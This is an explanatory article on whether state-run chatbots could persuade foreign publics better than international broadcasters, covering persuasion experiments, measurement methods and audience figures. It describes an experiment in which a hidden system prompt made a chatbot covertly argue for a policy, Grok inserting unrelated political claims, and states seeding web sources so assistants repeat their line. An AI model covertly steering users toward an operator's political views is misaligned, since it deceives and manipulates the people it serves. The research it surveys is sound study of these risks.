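# Will conversational AI persuade foreign publics better than international broadcasting did?

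## State broadcasting, chatbots and how persuasion is measured

International broadcasting consists of news and programmes that a state funds for audiences in other countries, by radio, television or online. An outlet funded this way is a state broadcaster. The best known are Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the United States funds; the BBC World Service, which depends on the British licence fee and a government grant; RT, formerly Russia Today; and CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television. Some of these newsrooms run their own affairs and others take direction from the state, but the term covers both.

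Since 2024, experiments with chatbots have raised the possibility that states could use them to argue a government's case to the same audiences, one person at a time. Whether this would work better than broadcasting did depends on how persuasive the chatbots are and how many people talk to them.

### A short history

British and German wireless stations sent press communiqués in Morse code during the First World War, but regular programmes began only with shortwave radio, whose signals carry between continents. The Dutch station PCJJ began in 1927 with programmes for the Dutch colonies, and the BBC opened its Empire Service in December 1932. Both broadcast mainly to their own countries' people overseas. Radio Moscow and, after 1933, Nazi Germany's stations broadcast to foreigners. Germany raised its shortwave output from two hours a day to eighteen and eventually broadcast in twelve languages.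 The BBC added German, French and Italian services in 1938, and the United States set up Voice of America in 1942.

During the Cold War the United States ran two kinds of station. Voice of America largely told the world about America. Radio Free Europe, aimed at Central and Eastern Europe, and Radio Liberation (later Radio Liberty), aimed at the Soviet Union, were "surrogate" stations that reported on events inside the listener's own country, as a free local press would have. The CIA funded both surrogates, and for years the government denied it. Price (2003), in *Public Diplomacy and Transformation of International Broadcasting*, distinguishes open broadcasters from clandestine or "black" stations, whose sponsors hide their role. The same distinction applies online today, where a state campaign that conceals who is behind it is a covert influence operation. The Soviet Union jammed Western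 stations by transmitting noise on the same frequency until the programme was unintelligible. By 1985 American stations were broadcasting about 2,300 programme hours a week and Soviet stations about 2,200.

Funding for international broadcasting then fell, and Price describes a crisis of purpose in the mid-1990s, when critics argued that CNN had made state stations unnecessary, Canada and Australia came close to closing theirs, and President Clinton proposed deep cuts to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. American funding rose again after the attacks of September 2001, mainly to reach the Muslim world, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia launched RT in 2005 and had spent about two billion dollars on it by 2013, a figure cited in *Competing propagandas* (Chernobrov and Briant, 2022). Most Western services shrank in the early 2020s (Germany's Deutsche Welle was an exception),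 while Russia, China and Iran had been raising their spending for years. Voice of America was down to about 200 staff in 2025.

### What governments want from it

Governments treat broadcasting as part of public diplomacy, in which they try to influence foreign publics directly, alongside diplomacy between officials. A government may want to inform people whose own media are censored, improve foreigners' opinion of the country, or change their views on a policy or how they vote. Each aim needs a different measure of success.

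State broadcasters' stated missions often combine reporting news with promoting a country's interests or views. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty exists to report news where governments ban a free press or where one is not fully established. Yet a stated task of its Russian-language channel, Current Time, is "to advance U.S. national interests". RT says its job is to acquaint foreigners with a Russian viewpoint on world events. Chernobrov and Briant define propaganda neutrally as communication for a specific persuasive purpose, which covers both countries' outlets and leaves open whose methods are honest.

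Many practitioners think that serving policy conflicts with providing credible news. An audience researcher with 40 years' experience, writing for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, argues that people turn to foreign stations for news more credible than their state media provide, so a station that serves policy loses the audience it needs. Price notes that histories of international broadcasting usually reach no firm conclusion about whether the stations achieved their goals, and that much of the testimony comes from memoirs by people with a record to defend.

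### Chatbots and the system prompt

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model that developers first train to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, and then train further to follow instructions. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so nobody writes the replies in advance.

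The simplest way to give a chatbot a position is through its system prompt, instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation and that users normally do not see. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) print the one they used in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Under the heading "Private confidential goals", roughly 140 words of plain English told the model that it was a proponent of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, without conditions). It was to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money or taxes and add a sentence or two in favour, at most once per conversation. An otherwise matching version told the model to argue against the policy. The comparison group's chatbot had the same prompt without the passage on universal basic income.

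In stealth persuasion, an assistant slips arguments into ordinary conversations without announcing it, whereas in overt persuasion it openly argues for a position on a set topic. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used overt prompts that told the model to use simple language, ask questions, acknowledge the other person's feelings, and anticipate and answer counter-arguments. Operators and outsiders can also influence what a chatbot says in other ways, including through further training of the model and the documents it finds when it searches the web.

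Unlike a radio talk, which has one script for everybody, a chatbot can try to persuade each person by answering their objections one after another and dropping arguments that aren't working. Scholars of broadcasting wanted this kind of exchange well before the technology existed. *Broadcasting as Bargaining in the Information Age* (2012) describes audiences who can easily dismiss foreign broadcasts that do not suit them, and proposals to replace one-way communication with dialogue.

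The other difference is cost. An extra listener costs a radio station almost nothing, but conversation used to need a paid person at the other end, and chatbots have made it cheap. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid professional fundraising canvassers £140 an hour to talk with participants, while Chen and colleagues paid about five US cents in computing costs per chatbot conversation. Getting someone to start the conversation is a separate expense.

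### Reach and trust

Reach is the share of a population that uses an outlet or a chatbot in a given period, usually a week. Broadcasters often publish a head count instead. For example, Chernobrov and Briant report Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's estimate of 33.9 million people a week, which must be divided by the population of the countries the broadcaster serves to give its reach. Weekly reach also counts someone who heard five minutes of music the same as someone who followed every bulletin.

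Researchers measure trust by asking people whether they believe an outlet, and the results depend heavily on who is asked. Regular listeners have chosen the station and tend to rate it well, while the general public includes people who have never heard of it and people who avoid it on principle. Trust among users and trust among all adults are therefore different measures, even for the same station in the same month.

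### Opinion effects and their units

An opinion effect is the difference in attitude between people exposed to a message and comparable people who were not. Regular listeners to a foreign station may have favoured that country before they tuned in, so comparing them with non-listeners proves little. Random assignment solves this problem because chance alone decides who gets the message. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to talk with an AI system or a human persuader, and then asked for the rating again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic. The effect is the difference in final ratings between the persuasion groups and the control group.

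Researchers can rarely assign radio stations to people at random, so they look for nearly random differences in exposure, such as when hills block a signal from one valley but not the next. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) describes similar work on American television, which used the largely arbitrary order in which towns' cable systems added Fox News.

The percentage point, one of the two main units for reporting effects, is a step on a scale of 100. A rise in support from 40 to 45 per cent is five points, but it is also an increase of 12.5 per cent, which sounds larger. Points measure different things in different studies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies they are steps in the average rating, so a gain of ten could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. In other studies they are changes in the share of people who support a policy.

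The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers in a sample, and researchers use it to compare results from questions with different scales. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 30, an effect of 0.1 SD is three points. Velez and colleagues combined three five-option questions into one index in SD units, with positive values for movement toward the side the chatbot argued for. They also converted the result into votes in an imaginary referendum, because few people find standard deviations intuitive. Any such conversion depends on the question and on how many people are near the dividing line.

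### Who receives the message

In a forced-exposure experiment, researchers assign or pay participants to take in a message. Under free choice, participants can skip it, as they can outside the experiment. In *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, Shen (2025) explains why results from forced exposure may not hold under free choice. People who would normally avoid a message may respond to it differently from people who seek it out. They might resist it because they had no choice, or they might be easier to persuade because the arguments are new to them.

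One design, by the political scientists Gaines and Kuklinski, recovers both effects, and Shen uses it. The experimenter splits participants at random into three groups. One must read the message, one must read something unrelated, and one chooses between the two. Since the groups are alike on average, any difference between the choosing group and the unrelated-reading group comes only from those who chose the message. So:

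effect on seekers = (average in choosing group − average in unrelated group) ÷ share who chose the message

effect on avoiders = (average in forced group − average in choosing group) ÷ share who chose the other text

The calculation assumes that a message has the same effect on a person who chooses it as it would if the experimenter had assigned it to them. Baum, Berinsky, Yamamoto and Justin de Benedictis-Kessner built a related design that also combines free choice and forced exposure in one experiment.

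Outside the laboratory, many people never receive the message assigned to them. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to the message, including those who never received it. To estimate the effect on people who received it because they were assigned to it, researchers divide the intention-to-treat effect by those people's share of the group. If assignment moves average opinion by two points and exposes an additional half of the group, the estimated effect on that half is four points. This method assumes that assignment changes opinion only through the message and does not lead anyone to avoid it.

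DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a further adjustment, the persuasion rate, for yes-or-no outcomes such as voting:

persuasion rate = (change in share who act ÷ change in share exposed) ÷ share not already persuaded

In their example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached only 10% of its targets, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 50%. The same mailing can look weak or strong depending on which number a writer quotes, and only the one-point figure measures the change in turnout.

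Researchers test whether an effect lasts by questioning the same people again later. Chen and colleagues did this after five weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues did it after five to ten months. Some participants drop out (about a third in Chen and colleagues' first study), which makes later estimates less precise and can bias them if the people who return differ from those who leave. The share of the effect that lasts is the later effect divided by the immediate one.

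### From one listener to a population

Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: people must receive a message before they can accept it. The researchers Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied similar reasoning to Facebook, multiplying the estimated persuasiveness of each headline by the number of people who saw it. In MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), Allen puts it this way: "Potential harm results from the combination of persuasion and exposure." Adding the size of the audience at one end and durability at the other gives a formula that fits a radio station as well as a chatbot:

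**effect on a population = share reached × share of those who receive the persuasive message × effect on a recipient × share of the effect that lasts**

For a broadcaster, the share reached is its weekly audience, and the recipients are the listeners who hear the relevant programme. For a chatbot, the share reached is its users, and the recipients are those who have a conversation in which the argument comes up. Because the terms multiply, doubling any one doubles the result, and a very persuasive message has little effect if almost nobody receives it. A forced-exposure experiment measures only the effect on a recipient. An intention-to-treat effect among a chatbot's users already includes the share who received the message, so multiplying by that share again would count non-receipt twice.

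The formula is only an accounting tool, and it has limits. Each term has to be measured among the people who remain after the previous one. If a station's few listeners already agree with it, an effect measured on the general public will be misleading. The formula also leaves out rival governments that argue back and listeners who pass an argument on to friends. It gives everyone's opinion equal weight, although Price's definition of international broadcasting includes influence over a country's leaders, and a few leaders may matter more than a million other people.

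Most disagreements about state chatbots are about one of these terms. Disputes about the share reached concern how many people abroad will use a chatbot that a given state can influence. The share who receive the message depends partly on how often politics comes up when people use an assistant for recipes and homework. On the effect on a recipient, researchers ask whether personalisation, fitting an argument to what the system knows about the individual, makes it stronger, and whether people discount an argument once a label identifies the government behind it. Durability is also disputed, and a single follow-up survey can miss part of it, because a station that people hear every week, or an assistant they use every day, may renew an effect before it fades.

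## Four answers to the question

Researchers and analysts have given four broad answers to the question of whether states will persuade foreign publics better with chatbots than they did with broadcasts. Some work suggests they will, because a conversation persuades better than a one-way message and costs almost nothing. Sceptics say they won't, because a chatbot can't make people talk about politics. Analysts of propaganda expect states to succeed by influencing the assistants people already use. Some political scientists doubt that foreign media failed, since they have found effects on receptive audiences.

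Few of these writers set out to compare chatbots with broadcasters. Most of the chatbot experiments tested domestic policy questions on British or American participants, and the research on foreign media rarely covers chatbots. Applying either body of research to a government that addresses foreigners requires extra assumptions, and no single writer defends all of them.

### Yes, because conversation persuades better

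The case for yes starts with an experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which a chatbot argued for a policy with some participants while others read a short persuasive text by the same model. The conversation changed opinions substantially more. The researchers suggest that anyone who wants to persuade the public may come to use chatbots routinely in place of one-way messages. A radio talk is also a one-way message, so if the result carries over to broadcasting, a state's chatbot would have more effect per person reached than its radio station.

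Chatbots have also beaten stronger rivals than a page of text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems out-argued professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They attributed this to how much information the systems could supply, and how quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that models from four leading American companies persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reached a similar result with voters during American, Canadian and Polish election campaigns.

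Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that extra training aimed at persuasion could matter more than the size of the model. In one test they added a second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies each time. With this help, a small, freely downloadable model was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. They conclude that people with modest resources could build a highly persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards in commercial products, for example to "foment political unrest among geopolitical adversaries". They also expect powerful organisations with access to the best training methods to have an advantage, so large and small states could both gain. Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, argues that this makes persuasion available to information operations at low cost, in any language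 and at any hour.

A foreign government would still face the suspicion that foreign stations have always faced. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether such suspicion makes a chatbot less persuasive by telling some Americans that their chatbot was Chinese and others that it was American. Before the conversation, people thought the "Chinese" chatbot was as competent as the "American" one but were less likely to think it had good intentions. It still changed their minds about as much. Liu and colleagues suspect that people judge a chatbot as a tool, whatever they think of the country that made it, and warn that labels showing a chatbot's origin may be weak protection against foreign influence operations. The test was mild, because both groups talked to the same American model and neither topic set the two countries against each other.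 The researchers note that a label might matter more if the chatbot argued for something that would benefit its own country, as it might on Taiwan or trade.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) raise the same concern in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the election experiments. Inaccurate claims would do more harm to states whose broadcasters depend on a reputation for accuracy, as the BBC World Service does, than to states running covert operations, which have no such reputation to protect.

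All this evidence comes from people who had already agreed to talk. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe attention as a "critical bottleneck". In ordinary life, many people have little interest in politics and plenty of other things to do, so the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best in the experiments may be the hardest to get them to have.

### No, because the audience was always the limit

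Sceptics generally accept the experimental results but doubt that they will translate into influence. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that shifting a settled view is harder still. The cost figures fit this argument. A chatbot conversation costs a few cents, but Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the full cost per persuaded voter, including reaching people, was between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than the price of a conversation alone would suggest.

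Velez and colleagues add that anyone who controls a popular assistant faces a dilemma. Overt persuasion can be very effective, but users can change the subject or switch to a rival. Stealth persuasion is harder to notice, but it barely changed opinions in their eight-week field experiment. More frequent or forceful remarks would be easier to detect. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people soon noticed. Even the restrained version in the experiment left users slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to recommend it. The operator also can't wait for users to bring up politics, because those who do are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

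Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, co-wrote both this experiment and the warning about the leading models, which he published with Chen and Le eight months earlier. The two sets of results are compatible. The earlier experiments measured the effect of a persuasive conversation, and the field experiment also measured how often such conversations occur. The field experiment reproduced the earlier finding too, since a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of occasional remarks. Their conclusions about risk differ. Chen, Kalla and Le argue that a growing number of people treat AI systems as authorities on politics, and that someone in control of those systems could mislead them. Velez and colleagues reply, in effect, that most users seldom give a chatbot the opportunity to persuade them.

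Sceptics doubted that audiences were easily persuaded long before chatbots existed. Wilde's *From Panic to Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, traces American fears of foreign propaganda to the 1920s and 1930s, when writers such as Walter Lippmann assumed that the media had direct power over an easily manipulated public. Later scholars mocked this as the "hypodermic needle" model, and the sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that the media mostly reinforced what people already thought. Wilde finds no consensus today that foreign propaganda works. Where it seems to succeed, the public often already doubted its country's institutions and leaders. Wilde infers that if researchers cannot work out how media change people's minds, foreign governments probably can't either.

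That inference is weaker for chatbots than for radio. A propagandist who can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work doesn't need to understand why they work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a second model to choose replies in this way. A broadcaster might wait months for an audience survey, so it could not learn nearly as fast. But the method only improves a conversation that has already started, so it doesn't help get people's attention.

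Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that AI moved voters in the 2026 US midterm elections, although campaigns and intelligence agencies had had the technology for some time. The first foreign influence operations that OpenAI reported had also gained almost no real audience. However, most of these cases involved one-way messages, in the form of AI-made advertisements and social media posts, so they are better evidence that AI has not solved the problem of getting people's attention than that conversations fail to persuade. The closest test of conversation was a campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and very few voters replied.

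The field experiment was also limited to American voters, a single economic policy and an assistant that its operator had instructed to be discreet. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they acknowledge that a company could have a larger effect by training its model to persuade or having it draw on biased sources, and that opportunities to persuade may grow as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives.

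### Yes, but through the assistants people already use

If few people would choose a foreign government's chatbot, that government can try to influence the chatbots they already use. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American national security research institute, and at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies propaganda and disinformation, think governments are already doing this.

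They start from how chatbots find news. When someone asks about a war, the chatbot often searches the web and summarises the pages it can read. Many newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' software, while state outlets such as RT and the Russian news agency TASS are free. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the record of a panel discussion, the FDD researcher Leah Siskind says that an ordinary search engine, by contrast, can put a newspaper at the top of its results even if it cannot read the article. Both organisations found that popular chatbots often cited state outlets when asked about current conflicts.

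Joseph Bodnar, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, thinks this is partly accidental, because of what is free to read, and partly deliberate. The deliberate method is source seeding, which means publishing material so that chatbots absorb or cite it. Some researchers call it "LLM grooming". Bodnar's main example is the Pravda network, dozens of websites that have published about seven million articles. Publishing in bulk doesn't always work, though. Another operation, CopyCop, runs hundreds of fake news sites, and Bodnar knows of no chatbot that has cited them.

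A state can also have influence through models built under its own rules. Jamil Jaffer, who directs the National Security Institute at George Mason University, told the same panel that Chinese models tend to give answers closer to Beijing's position on Taiwan and say little about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. American companies are building these models into products whose customers may not know which model they are using. Jaffer worries less about obvious censorship than about small, unnoticed biases that affect decisions over years.

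This route avoids the sceptics' strongest objection, because the user starts the conversation and chooses the topic. It may also avoid suspicion of foreigners, because the speaker appears to be a familiar assistant. Radio offered governments little comparable except clandestine stations, which still had to find listeners.

However, a citation doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. A chatbot might cite RT only to report what the Russian government had said, as a newspaper might. Bodnar also found that chatbots cited Russian state media more often when the question was slanted, so people who already leaned towards Moscow's view would have seen it most. That looks more like the reinforcement Klapper described than like persuasion. To show that source seeding changes opinions, researchers would need to compare people who received the affected answers with people who received similar answers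 without the seeded sources.

### The premise is too strong, because receptive audiences did respond

Some political scientists think foreign media influenced certain people under certain conditions, so chatbots would not be improving on zero effect. They think the useful question is whether AI will face the same conditions.

In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) gave voters incentives to read political news from The China Times before Taiwan's 2020 election. The China Times is a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in mainland China. Reading it increased support for the candidate Beijing preferred, mainly among people with no party allegiance and those already friendly to China, many of whom were unsure about their own side's unconventional candidate. Sceptics of China hardly changed their votes, and their view of China tended to get worse.

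Kao attributes this to what people already believed and how strongly they believed it. A slanted outlet can win over people without firm opinions and reassure wavering sympathisers, but it gives opponents something to argue with. This would explain why results from other countries vary. Kao cites research that found significant effects, such as work by Mattingly and colleagues on Chinese state media, and research that found little or no effect, such as work by Eady and colleagues on Russian Twitter accounts in 2016. Kao expects Chinese influence to succeed more often in regions where opinion of China is better, such as Latin America and Africa.

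Wilde also thinks that propaganda's effect depends on conditions in the target country, so Wilde and Kao differ partly in emphasis. Wilde sees those conditions as a reason not to panic about foreign influence, while Kao uses them to identify the voters it can reach. Taiwan had many such voters, since people with no party allegiance made up about 40% of the electorate.

The China Times is a local outlet, and Taiwan does not allow Chinese state media to broadcast there. Kao suggests that a known local source may give Beijing's arguments more legitimacy than its own channels could, and notes a common view that Chinese state media have little appeal. The case therefore supports the idea that foreign governments can influence opinion through a familiar intermediary, which is close to what the FDD panel feared from chatbots. It is weaker evidence that state broadcasting can do the same.

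Kao does not discuss AI, but if the argument extends to chatbots, they will persuade undecided and sympathetic people and harden opponents. Experiments so far only partly fit this prediction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of methods would move people who initially disagreed more than it would move the average participant, though people who disagree also have more room to move on the scale. In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, open arguments also changed minds on both sides. But these experiments covered British policy questions and, in the American case, a universal basic income, which arouse weaker loyalties than China does in Taiwan. A chatbot may not have the same success with someone who regards the government behind it as a threat.

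### Where the answers part

The four answers depend on six disputed points.

1. Whether broadcasting failed. Wilde doubts that foreign propaganda achieves much. Kao and Mattingly and colleagues found effects, and the more broadcasts achieved, the more a chatbot has to do to beat them.

2. Whether dialogue adds force. Conversations have beaten short texts and advertisements. But a single conversation is very different from years of listening to the same station, and some of the advantage may come from the amount of information a chatbot supplies. That explanation is itself in dispute: Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling models to use more facts made some of them more persuasive and others less so.

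3. Whether personalisation adds force. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that it added very little. Velez and colleagues point out that an assistant which remembers its user's earlier conversations might gain more trust than a stranger in a survey.

4. Whether people discount a foreign speaker. Liu and colleagues found that a Chinese label did not reduce persuasion, whereas Kao's sceptical voters resisted a newspaper they associated with Beijing. The issue in Taiwan directly involved Chinese interests, and the issues in the chatbot experiment did not.

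5. Whether the conversations happen. Velez and colleagues and Simon think that people seldom discuss politics with chatbots for long. The FDD panel was concerned with people who ask an assistant for news, which is a smaller commitment than a debate and may be much more common.

6. Whether a state can get into them. A government could build its own persuasive chatbot, but it would then have to attract users, as a radio station has to attract listeners. Seeding sources or supplying the underlying model avoids that problem, at the price of less control over what the assistant finally tells people.

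## How many people state broadcasters reach, and how far they are trusted

The largest Western broadcasters report weekly audiences in the hundreds of millions. The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and several smaller networks, reported 427 million adult users a week outside the United States in its *FY 2024 Agency Performance Report* (2025). In July 2026 the BBC (2026) announced that 355 million people a week used the World Service, up from the 313 million it had reported a year earlier (BBC, 2025). The BBC's total of 502 million also includes its other news services and the programmes its commercial arm distributes abroad.

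USAGM also asks weekly users whether they find a network's content "very" or "somewhat" trustworthy, and adds the two answers together.

| Network | Weekly audience, 2024 | Weekly users who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice of America | 362 million | 86% |
| Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty | 47.6 million | 82% |
| Middle East Broadcasting Networks (Arabic) | 33.5 million | 83% |
| Radio Free Asia | not reported | 98%, in Cambodia, Myanmar and Rohingya refugee camps only |
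| Radio and TV Martí (aimed at Cuba) | 3.2 million | not reported |

The National Audit Office reported in *BBC World Service achieved savings but sees a fall in audiences* that the World Service ranked first for trust, reliability and independence in the BBC's own 2024–25 global survey.

About 4.6 billion people aged 15 or over live outside the United States and China, so a weekly audience of 427 million is roughly 9% of them. Reach varies widely by country. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reached 8.8% of adults in Uzbekistan, 10.5% in Belarus, 16.3% in Kosovo and 29.5% in Ukraine.

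### The American shutdown and the British cuts

These American figures describe the audience before March 2025, when President Trump ordered USAGM to cut its work to the legal minimum. The agency placed 994 of its 1,147 federal employees on leave and dropped 594 of its 602 contract workers, according to *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week* (Hong, 2026). Voice of America stopped broadcasting for the first time since the Second World War. The administration's next budget request included $153 million for an "orderly shutdown" of the agency, according to USAGM's *Agency Financial Report* page, but Congress appropriated $653 million.

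In March 2026 federal judge Royce Lamberth ruled the wind-down unlawful and ordered more than 1,000 employees back to work. About 420 were still on paid leave in July. The State Department's inspector general concluded that USAGM had not followed key practices when it cut Voice of America and Radio Free Asia (Coats 2026, *USAGM Agrees To Six Changes After Inspector General Review*). In November an appeals court held that Kari Lake, the Trump appointee who led the cuts, had unlawfully tried to fire Voice of America's director (Katz 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

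The court victories have restored only a little of the service. Voice of America broadcast in 49 languages before the order and in eight by October 2026, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* kept by Save VOA, a campaign to restore the station. VOA's main English website reopened that month with translated stories, but English broadcasts had not resumed. News reports still quote an audience of more than 360 million, which is very unlikely for a station working in eight languages.

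The World Service has had similar but milder trouble. Its funding fell by 21% in real terms between 2021–22 and 2025–26, and its reach dropped by 47 million in one year after it closed radio and television services, according to the National Audit Office's *BBC World Service savings programmes* (2025). Online growth has since won back most of that loss. A state broadcaster's reach also depends heavily on the local partners that agree to distribute it. Voice of America's audience fell by 2.4 million in Turkey and 1.6 million in Ukraine in 2020 after important local stations stopped carrying its programmes, according to USAGM's *Voice of America remains a trustworthy global news source* (2020).

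### How broadcasters count their audiences

USAGM commissions face-to-face or telephone surveys of nationally representative samples of adults. Interviewers ask whether people have listened to, watched or read one of its outlets in the past seven days, and anyone who has done so even once counts toward the weekly audience. The agency multiplies the share who say yes by the adult population, so 5% of a country with 20 million adults adds a million people to the total.

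Someone who hears Voice of America on the radio and follows Radio Free Asia online would be counted twice if analysts simply added the networks' audiences together, so they remove the overlap, a step called de-duplication. USAGM's last full survey of China, in 2017, found 44 million weekly users of Radio Free Asia and 41 million of Voice of America. These add up to 85 million, but only 65 million different people, because about 20 million used both. The BBC also de-duplicates its Global Audience Measure across television, radio, websites and social media, as Mediaweek explained in *This is a proper news audience*.

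Because no broadcaster can survey every country every year, USAGM keeps using a survey for up to five years and then removes it. It therefore dropped China's audience of 65 million from its total in 2023, by which time the Chinese authorities had made another face-to-face survey impossible. The agency tried an online panel of volunteers instead, but local research firms refused to ask about Radio Free Asia or Voice of America's Chinese-language programmes. They would ask only about Voice of America in English, which 5.5% of internet users said they had used in the past week. USAGM leaves this audience of about 45 million out of its official total. North Korea, Tibet and Xinjiang are missing too, because nobody can run a representative survey there. The published figures probably understate the audience in these places.

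### Why the totals tend to flatter

Elsewhere, the published figures are more likely to be too high, because the broadcasters commission the surveys, choose the questions and use the results to defend their budgets. USAGM's figures, for example, appear in a report to Congress that compares each network's audience with a target. This doesn't mean that anyone invents the numbers, and USAGM publishes its definitions in unusual detail, but small decisions about method can make a large difference. Barrett Media's *How Impactful is Voice of America on the Global Radio Stage?* reports that the audience researcher Kim Elliott thinks a change of method explains a big jump in the American broadcasters' total audience between 2017 and 2018.

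Surveying more places also raises the total, even if listening hasn't changed. USAGM described its 2024 audience as its largest ever, but that year it added countries it had not surveyed for more than five years, including Chad, Niger, Belarus and Uzbekistan. The reported audience of Radio and TV Martí rose from 0.8 million to 3.2 million because the agency began counting listeners in Venezuela, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico, but it had no new data from Cuba, the stations' target country.

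The seven-day rule does not measure how much people listen or watch, and this matters more as audiences move to social media, where they come across short videos without looking for them. The BBC attributes the latest growth of its Portuguese service for Brazil (58%) and its Spanish service (40%) mainly to TikTok and Instagram. The figures also depend on people remembering what they used and recognising the name when an interviewer reads it out. Some will say yes out of politeness, and where listening is risky, some listeners will say no.

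### What RT and CGTN claim, and what others find

RT's claims about the size of its audience have varied widely. In 2012 it said it reached 430 million people, according to The Moscow Times (2012). Surveys by the market research firm Ipsos put its weekly television audience at 70 million in 2015 and 100 million in 2017, as RT (2018) announced. The audience can hardly have fallen so far between 2012 and 2015, so the 2012 figure almost certainly counted everyone whose cable or satellite service carried the channel. Five million of the 2017 viewers were in nine countries that Ipsos had added to the survey. In the 38 countries it surveyed both times, the audience rose to 95 million. When Voice of America, a rival broadcaster, asked Ipsos about the 100 million figure, the researcher in charge confirmed it but said that Ipsos had not measured RT's online audience.

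Ratings agencies and academics have found a much smaller presence in the West. Ellen Mickiewicz, a scholar of Russian media, noted that RT had 0.05% of British television viewing in 2015, less than the Welsh-language public channel. Her *New info re RT* adds that it had no programme among the top 94 on cable news in the United States. These figures can be consistent with the Ipsos survey, because share of viewing measures time and weekly reach measures people. A channel that many people watch briefly can have a respectable reach and almost no share. Mickiewicz understates RT's reach when she describes its 36 million European viewers as less than 0.1% of the potential audience. Europe has about 740 million people, so the true figure is nearly 5%.

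RT's websites did little better. *Mapping the website and mobile app audiences of Russia's foreign communication outlets* (2022) uses internet traffic measurements from 21 countries, so it does not depend on people's memories. On average, RT's sites and apps reached 1.05% of internet users a month, and those of Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, reached 0.79%. Neither exceeded 5% in any of the countries in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Weekly figures would be lower. RT's social media numbers were far more impressive, but Nieman Lab (2022) warned that they were among the easiest to manipulate. After the invasion, cable companies, app stores and governments in many countries removed or banned RT, so the website and app figures are probably too high for Western countries today.

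There is less independent evidence about CGTN. Its editor-in-chief says that its 100 "influencer studios", in which employees post as individual personalities, have more than 60 million followers. *CGTN and its influencer studios*, an investigation by Too Simple, a newsletter on Chinese media, describes how the broadcaster has used advertising to increase followers and views. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, CGTN said its online presenters had reached more than 200 million people overseas. It also praised a set of short explanatory videos from the same campaign, which had received nearly 27,000 views in 24 hours. The two figures cover different material, but only the second counts views.

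Recall surveys may also miss a good part of whatever audience CGTN's studios have. Many of the studios' accounts leave out the broadcaster's name and logo, so a regular viewer could honestly tell an interviewer that they never watch CGTN.

### RT on YouTube

YouTube counts every view, which avoids the errors that memory and politeness introduce into surveys. But a view count does not show whether or how the broadcaster influenced viewers. Robert Orttung and Elizabeth Nelson tested RT's performance against its aims in *Russia Today's strategy and effectiveness on YouTube* (2019). They collected the titles of 70,220 videos that RT posted in several languages between February 2015 and January 2017. They found that RT's strategy was to court Arabic, Russian and Spanish speakers, bypass local media to promote the Kremlin's aims, and advertise Russian achievements, especially in Syria.

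RT did relatively well with Russian, Spanish and global English-speaking audiences. It did poorly with Arabic speakers, whom Orttung and Nelson identify as its main target. A worldwide total would have hidden this failure, because views from lower-priority audiences would have made up for low Arabic viewership.

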